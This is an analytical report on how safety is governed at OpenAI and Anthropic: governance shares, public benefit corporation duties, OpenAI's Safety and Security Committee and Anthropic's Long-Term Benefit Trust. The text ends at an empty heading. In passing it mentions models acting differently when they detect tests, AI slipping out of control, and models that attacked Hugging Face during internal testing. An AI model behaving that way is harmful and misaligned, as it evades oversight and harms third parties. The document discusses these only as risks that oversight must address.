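# How safety is governed at frontier AI developers beyond share ownership

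## How AI companies are owned, and what else can govern safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Like other companies, they have shareholders, and corporate law uses share ownership to settle who is in charge. But many decisions that affect safety arise well below the shareholder level, such as whether to release a model, which tests it must pass first, and who can examine it during training. To govern these decisions, developers have set up board safety committees, written safety policies and contracts with outside testers, among other arrangements. How much these arrangements depend on who owns the company varies considerably between developers.

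### Shares, votes and directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors by voting their shares, and the board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business. The most relevant rules here are Delaware's, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their operating companies there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. Roughly, they must inform themselves before they decide and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, usually want board seats as well. Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* how control of the board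 then lets investors hire and fire senior management.

Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their equity. If a company has 100 million shares, and the founders hold 15 million with ten votes each while outside investors hold 85 million with one vote each, the founders cast 150 million votes and the investors 85 million. The founders then have about 64% of the votes with 15% of the equity. If all the shares vote together on every board seat, the founders choose the whole board, and through it the chief executive, who may well be one of them. At ten votes to one, they would have a majority with anything above one-eleventh of the shares, a little over 9%. The founders of Google and Meta keep control through shares with extra votes.

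A governance share goes further by separating votes from money entirely. Delaware lets a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) give any class of shares the sole right to elect one or more directors. Suppose the company in the example has five directors and issues one more share, which pays nothing and has no resale value but lets its holder elect three of them. The founders' 64% now gets them only two seats, and they can't gain a third by buying more ordinary shares. They also can't remove the other three directors without cause, because only the class that elected those directors can do that. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T shares both work this way, though the Class T shares do carry a financial claim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, call that claim "very small" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

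Ten-vote shares and governance shares put different people in charge. Founders with ten-vote shares still gain financially when the company becomes more valuable, while a governance share is designed to give its holder no such gain. Some critics consider that design dangerous.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. This gives directors a firm legal basis for delaying a profitable model because it looks dangerous.

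It is hard to make a director do this balancing. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a low bar. Unless the charter provides otherwise or the director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so a company can shield its directors from paying damages for it. Under these provisions, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue over the board's balancing decision, though they may have other claims.

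Only stockholders can bring such a suit, and only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of stock if all shares had the same value, but after a listing they would need only $2 million. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit, but it doesn't have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

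So the right to enforce the public purpose belongs to investors, who have the least obvious reason to use it. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, calls nonsense the old argument that stockholders have every reason to avoid doing harm because they are "residual claimants", who get paid only after the company has satisfied everyone else. He argues that investors often recover their capital and more from companies that never make good the damage they cause, citing tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. He would rely mainly on outside regulation and, at first, hold companies strictly liable when their use of AI injures people, so victims would not have to prove fault.

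### Why control of the board does not settle safety

Even if the right people elect the board, directors know mostly what management tells them. Most are part-timers who meet a handful of times a year. They cannot inspect a model themselves, because finding out whether it can break into a bank's network, or whether it behaves differently when it seems to detect a test, takes specialists, computing power and often weeks of work. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a board can do its legal duty and still be poorly informed.

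As of October 2024, OpenAI's board got its information about the chief executive's decisions through people whom the chief executive had picked. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the reporting process. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leadership and the board. The board could overrule the leadership. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and nothing in the policy protected its members from removal. The group could also recommend that nobody act if it thought a risk was not a real problem.

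AI may make boards less well informed. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model chief executives who share information with directors partly because they want advice in return. Having an AI adviser weakens that motive. In the model, firms respond by making boards less independent so that chief executives will share more, and monitoring suffers. Directors who also use AI recover part of the loss. This is a theory about companies in general, and nobody has tested it on AI developers, but it suggests that better tools will not simply remove a board's dependence on management.

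Developers, governments and outside researchers have tried to fill the gap with six kinds of mechanism, none of which requires owning shares. Alignment oversight gives someone the power to review and act on evidence that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A safety framework is a written policy that sets out in advance which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. In safety audits, people who did not produce a developer's safety claims check them against evidence. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before attackers do. Training-run transparency lets outsiders know what happens while a model is still being trained, before there is a finished product to test. A fallback arrangement sets out what to do if the safeguards fail, such as pausing training or withholding the model.

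A company can adopt most of these measures by board resolution or contract, and can usually drop them the same way unless a law requires them.

### Whether such safeguards last

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-law scholar at Harvard, doubts that they do. He wrote in December 2023, just after the crisis at OpenAI that has shaped most of this debate. On 17 November, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. By Fan and Nguyen's count, about 670 of 700 employees threatened to do so. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

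Tallarita's position, as Caputo relays it, is that internal safety teams will not last unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. But he does not expect even that power to resist the profit motive for long. Matteo Gatti explains why in a June 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss one another's work. Investors with no votes can still hire away the people who make the company valuable, which amounts to buying it without paying its shareholders. And if lawyers did write a watertight ban on putting profit first, the company would struggle to raise money against rivals that had left the matter vague. More generally, contracts cannot foresee everything, so corporate governance gives someone the right to decide when the unforeseen happens. That right is worth little if the decision concerns an AI system that no longer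 responds to control. Tallarita's answer is government control of the sort that applies to nuclear materials and biohazards. In the meantime, he would have companies appoint directors with more varied viewpoints and expect them to devote enough time to the job.

The OpenAI episode complicates the idea that safeguards need a counterweight to the chief executive, because the board was one. It used the strongest power that corporate law offers and lost within a week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, seems to explain this better. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments because directors fear a takeover or believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. The usual remedies take power away from shareholders. The chapter argues that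 the pressure at AI developers comes instead from "superstakeholders", such as employees with equity and big technology companies that supply money and computing power. A governance share does not protect against this pressure, because superstakeholders don't need votes to exert it.

Those who favour specialised oversight argue that boards lack knowledge as well as power. Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee, modelled on the audit committees that listed companies already have under American securities rules. Its members would be three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They would keep up with the risks, consult experts inside and outside the company, propose a compliance framework and require periodic audits. The comparison with auditing is reasonable up to a point, since directors aren't expected to take a company's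 accounts on trust either. But the committee would only review and recommend, and the full board would still decide. The proposal also leaves open who elects the three experts. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association might publish the list of candidates, which would do little to make the committee independent of investors.

Caputo would protect the safety teams themselves, borrowing from American agencies that a president cannot easily control. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, can lose their posts only for cause, and do not depend on Congress for their budget. A developer could have its board ratify appointments to the safety teams, protect the members from dismissal, set aside money for their work that does not depend on the company's growth, and let them report directly to the board. Caputo admits that this would slow decisions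 down. He also thinks that the top-level counterweight must stay and that outside regulation remains necessary, which brings his view closer to Tallarita's. Both expect little from a safety team that the chief executive can dissolve, but Caputo thinks a company can write in protection against that.

Most of this literature concerns overseers who do too little, but *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter, concerns overseers whose interventions backfire. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, divestment and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently, the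 reverse of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI in 2023 a similar case, since reportedly safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They know of only three firms that have had guardians able to override investors, so the pattern rests on two cases, and whether OpenAI became less safe is a matter of judgement. Still, a power to block a company's decisions can harm the purpose it is meant to serve, which is useful to know before granting it.

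### Five questions for any overseer

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can look up, or at least ask for. The same five questions apply to a board committee, an outside auditor and a government testing team.

1. Who appoints the overseer? At OpenAI in 2024 the answer for the Safety Advisory Group was the chief executive, and that told Caputo most of what he needed to know.
2. What may it see? Access can stop at the finished model, or extend to training records, internal documents and conversations with staff.
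3. What may it stop? Some overseers can only advise. Others can delay a release, and a few can halt training.
4. To whom may it report? An auditor whose findings go only to management is in a different position from one who can publish them, and a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from a published report, lies somewhere in between.
5. Who can remove it or rewrite its powers? A board that sets up a safety committee by resolution can normally disband it by resolution. A right in the company's charter is harder to undo, and how much harder depends on whose consent an amendment needs.

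## OpenAI: a safety committee inside the controlling nonprofit

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had the legal power to do so. They sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which managed the commercial company, and investors could not vote to reverse the decision. But the nonprofit had little money at stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal advocates, AI policy campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, cites press reports that the nonprofit owned about 2% of the equity. Employees and investors, who had far more to lose, got Altman reinstated within days.

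OpenAI has since narrowed its nonprofit's control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, no longer manages the business, but it appoints the company's directors, and a committee of its board can stop the company from releasing a model. This formally gives the final decision on safety to a body outside the company that earns the revenue, although nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

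### From advice to approval

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman, the chief executive. Two senior safety figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI earlier that month, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products". Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's role on the committee might draw scrutiny after that.

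The committee's membership soon changed. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust against attack, joined the board and the SSC. Altman left the committee in September 2024. On 15 September, the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority in a written resolution. OpenAI has not published the resolution, which still defines much of what the committee can do.

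### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit held charitable assets in California, and it was a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represented its beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. In late October 2025 both offices agreed not to object to the revised plan, and OpenAI made 20 commitments in return.

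OpenAI now consists of two entities, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models. After the restructuring, the Foundation held the Class N shares and about 26% of the PBC's equity, worth around $130 billion at the time.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of share with voting rights over directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and only the Foundation's board can give them up.

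Other stockholders kept one power over the board. A two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove a PBC director, though the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's charter departs from Delaware's default rule here. With 26% of the votes against them, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds, assuming one vote per share. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so stockholders could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not choose a less cautious one.

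The Class N shares don't fully separate control from financial gain, because the Foundation also owns so much ordinary stock. It also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might be better off with caution, and could affect the SSC's decisions about releases. The Foundation would presumably spend any gains on charity rather than on its directors, but a charity with large plans still has reasons to want a high valuation.

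### The mission-only rule

The most unusual commitment is a rule in OpenAI's charter that, on safety and security issues, directors of its public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. PBC directors normally balance several interests, but on these issues OpenAI's "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers every decision that SSC members make in that role.

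Suppose tests leave some doubt about whether a finished model's safeguards work, and releasing it would bring in a billion dollars over the next three months. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that revenue when deciding whether to release the model, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the danger.

Directors could still reach the same answer because people disagree about what the mission requires. Revenue pays for safety research, and a director might sincerely believe that humanity does better if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts that OpenAI has previously suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. Because the rule excludes a motive, it would be hard to prove that a director had broken it.

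Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither entity's mission explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He seems right about the wording but perhaps too pessimistic about the law. The Delaware Department of Justice, one of the two offices that would enforce the mission, describes it as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The PBC also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety.

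The agreement's biggest improvement on ordinary public benefit corporation law is in enforcement. Under that law, only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under the agreement, the attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors, who owe their duties to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that either office could, in principle, step in if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

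### What the committee can see and stop

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and its authority over the PBC comes from a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. That contract is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power matters because the company writes those thresholds itself and could make them lenient.

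The committee's power before release is less clear. It oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models, but the strongest measure named in the California Attorney General's memorandum is halting a release. Requiring a company to suspend a training run or an internal test may or may not count as a mitigation measure. The answer is presumably in the unpublished resolution or contract. This matters in practice because the models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during OpenAI's internal testing, when there was no release to halt.

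Formally, the committee has broad access to information. Its chair, who may not serve as a PBC director, can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives all the information that the PBC's directors receive. The PBC must also give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Under these rights, the SSC could ask for a team of engineers and a copy of the test logs. Whether it has ever made such a request is not public.

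The commitments also create several lines of reporting to the state:

- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a significant reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
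- It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

None of these lines runs from the SSC itself, since the company writes the public report and a different committee meets the attorney general. The notice periods give the attorney general three weeks to examine a plan, with outside experts at the Foundation's expense, and to decide whether to go to court, but they don't give the attorney general a veto. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

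### Two formal requests for delay

Most of what outsiders know about the SSC's work comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit business. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, considered the change a betrayal of its mission. He lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), but Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript.

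Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that waiting for an answer had also delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

This sworn testimony shows that the committee does more than receive presentations, but Kolter's quoted answers don't identify the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring, because the SSC already had its powers in September 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would cost the company much money. There is no public record of the SSC trying to block a release while a competitor took OpenAI's customers, which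 would be a bigger demand than holding a model for a week while staff finish a test.

### Nine directors on both boards

In the same report, published in September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's 20 commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potential breaches: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board. The other four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due. These ratings are milder than the accompanying criticism might suggest, and they reflect how little of the arrangement outsiders can check.

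Their main structural complaint is that the boards overlap. When they wrote, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the PBC. The power to appoint and remove PBC directors therefore belonged mostly to the people it was meant to discipline. Not For Private Gain had pointed out a year earlier that if those nine felt loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would chiefly protect them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. They cited a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid from Musk. Such rights may also be useful for safety, but only if the directors who control them want to use them that way.

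Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead two other customers, the bank Nubank and the financial company BNY. Altman is the only director who is also an employee. The memorandum requires independent directors to have no interest that could compromise their judgement, but it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics one year after the restructuring, reports that Altman personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

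A second complaint is that nobody seems to work for the committee. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and the ones it has announced work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in early September. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders have partly forgotten the Foundation's supervisory role. That may be reading too much into an answer about research staff. Still, a committee without staff has to rely on the company to tell it about safety problems. The critics don't know, for instance, whether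 anyone told the SSC about the security failures that preceded the July attack.

The third complaint is that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", the phrase that defines the scope of both the mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right. Releasing a model that could help to build a biological weapon surely counts. A contract with the Pentagon, a lobbying campaign against a safety law or a decision to spend less on monitoring might or might not. The more narrowly OpenAI reads the phrase, the more decisions go back to ordinary balancing. California's attorney general should know more than the public about this, because OpenAI agreed to hand over the contract that creates the approval right. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish the relevant wording, which would settle much of the argument.

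### OpenAI's answer and the second outside director

OpenAI gave its fullest public account of the arrangement on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. The Foundation said the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the PBC. The Foundation also credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework, and argued that governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". OpenAI had earlier said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the July attack.

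Christiano fits that description. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he asks the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders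 can verify.

Christiano's appointment answers one of the critics' points. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like the SSC's chair, does not sit on the PBC's board. He will attend that board's meetings only as a non-voting observer, and he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text, unlike Delaware's, refers to a "current" director, which could conceivably mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. But even *OpenAI Report Card* treats the condition as met, while calling it the bare minimum.

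The appointment probably matters more on the SSC than on the full board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, so they can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any use of the Class N shares. On the SSC, a second specialist who owes no duty to the PBC's stockholders could change which questions the committee asks. The agreement requires only the chair to come from outside the PBC's board, so directors who serve on both boards may hold a majority on the committee too. The four outside organisations that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced in November 2026 could add some expertise, if their findings reach the committee.

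OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed on 28 October 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no report in early September, before it was due. OpenAI must report "at least annually", which sets no exact date, so a late report would not necessarily be a breach. The coalition had given OpenAI a list of eight topics to cover, including when the SSC has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and how directors manage their two sets of duties. Without the report, the best evidence of when the SSC has used its powers remains Kolter's testimony, which exists only because Musk sued. Relations with California have meanwhile worsened. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices.

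### Two safety frameworks

Most safety decisions never reach the SSC because staff settle them under OpenAI's written policies. The older and broader policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from late 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect on 15 April 2025 and tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

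In outline, staff test whether a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level in one of the three areas. The Safety Advisory Group then judges which threats are realistic, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then advises the company's leadership. The SSC has authority over this process and can require more than the framework does.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for reducing risks "sufficiently" and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and governs them. A contemporary critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the structure had become more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how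 confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes clear that it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under that law.

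Not For Private Gain compared the Preparedness Framework with the newer legal document and found the legal document weaker in several places. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, but under the legal document it "may solicit and obtain input". The legal document does not assign the Safety Advisory Group the three judgements it makes under the older framework. It deals largely with models that OpenAI deploys to outsiders, while the older framework also covers models used only internally. It also omits the older framework's promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level.

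OpenAI (2026) anticipated this sort of criticism, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law currently requires. The criticism and the reply can both be true, because OpenAI has a fuller policy that it can break without a penalty under SB 53 and a thinner one that it can't. Any developer has a reason to arrange things this way, since each extra promise in the enforceable document could lead to another fine. OpenAI may still intend to keep the promises that SB 53 doesn't enforce.

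Even the thinner document has caused disputes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar claim from a watchdog about another model.

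The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year. By early September 2026, the version in force was 17 months old and mentioned neither the division into two entities nor the SSC's power to halt a release. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework in response to the July attack and the growing hacking abilities of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this, but objects that the company should not need an accident before it revises a policy for preparing ahead of time.

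### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be listed in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, links Vélez and Vince's arrival in July to these plans. In mid-October, Arroyo still called the listing "potential".

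A listing alone would leave the Foundation in control, because the Class N shares would remain and the PBC would still need the Foundation's approval to weaken them. But underwriters or large investors might ask for changes as a condition of buying, and the Foundation's board could agree after giving the attorneys general their 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm before any listing that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

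Even if nobody changes the documents, each sale of new shares dilutes the Foundation's stake. The coalition estimates that the stake fell from 26% to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, if all of that money bought new shares. At 22%, the other stockholders need about 86% of the remaining shares to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, and at 15% they would need 78%. Both figures are high, particularly with thousands of small investors who seldom vote, so removing a director this way is likely to stay difficult for some time.

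A listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty. They need a 2% stake to do so, which was worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough. An investor who disliked a delayed release could then argue that the delay was really a commercial decision, so the directors should have weighed the stockholders' returns. The directors would answer that it was a safety decision and that their charter forbade them to consider those returns. Even if the directors won, such a case could force a judge to define "safety and security", which OpenAI has not yet done publicly.

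After a listing, if the SSC halted an important release, the market would also respond within minutes, and both employees and the Foundation could see how much money the decision had cost them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*, indicates how much the Foundation has at stake. If nearly all of that sum is OpenAI stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the charity about $17 billion. The mission-only rule requires its directors to ignore this loss when they make safety decisions. In 2023 the nonprofit had much less money to lose, and the pressure on it came from others.

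Selling shares to the American public would probably help OpenAI's critics in one way, because companies that do so have to file their charters and material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If OpenAI's lawyers decide that the agreement behind the SSC's approval right is material, anyone will be able to read it.

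## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a safety policy run by management

Anthropic's best-known safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect four of its seven directors. The trust has no say over individual models, whereas OpenAI gave a committee of its nonprofit the power to halt a model's release. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, management decides whether to train and release each model.

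Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing documents resolved some old questions about the Trust. They also introduced a special share for the company's seven co-founders, who can now outvote all other stockholders on most matters the Trust doesn't control.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities, the effects of a transaction on people outside it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or leave, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of its model has no such option. Directors of a public benefit corporation may take that person into account, but only stockholders can hold them to it. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as a stockholder whose interests differ from those of the other stockholders.

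This stockholder is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust instead serves a goal. This trust shares Anthropic's goal, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances stockholders' financial interests against this goal and the interests of people the company affects. Safety is therefore not their only concern, and no published rule requires them to ignore money on safety questions, as OpenAI's rule requires of its directors.

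The Trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its terms. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement instead gives the right to enforce them to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The company and these stockholders seem more likely to complain that the trustees were too strict than too lenient. At OpenAI, by comparison, two state attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission.

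The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Before making an appointment, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they then notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board and decide by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed indefinitely. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often, though such terms could also make it easier to drop a dissenter quietly.

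Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Morley and colleagues do not say who would settle a dispute about what is reasonable. At OpenAI, that decision belongs to the Foundation's board.

### From one director to four

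The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. At first this stock let the trustees elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised enough money, giving the trustees a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic started gradually so that it could correct an untested design, and because it thought young companies often work best with fewer parties to consult.

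The board has since grown to seven. By Zinner's account, the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, although one of the four seats needs a further approval. The Trust can also generally remove the directors it elects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its listing, Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally and no longer carries any financial claim.

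Class T also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which examines the charter in force shortly before the listing, gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can't veto either transfer, but the notice gives them time to press their directors to oppose it.

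If the trustees were convinced that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order a delay. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they could not directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, either. They could ask for the test results and tell the directors what they thought. If the directors they had elected refused to act, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could instruct Amodei or dismiss him. Either step would take four votes on a full board of seven, so all four trustee-elected directors would have to agree unless another director joined them. This process could easily take longer than the time left before a planned release.

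### The people on the Trust and the board

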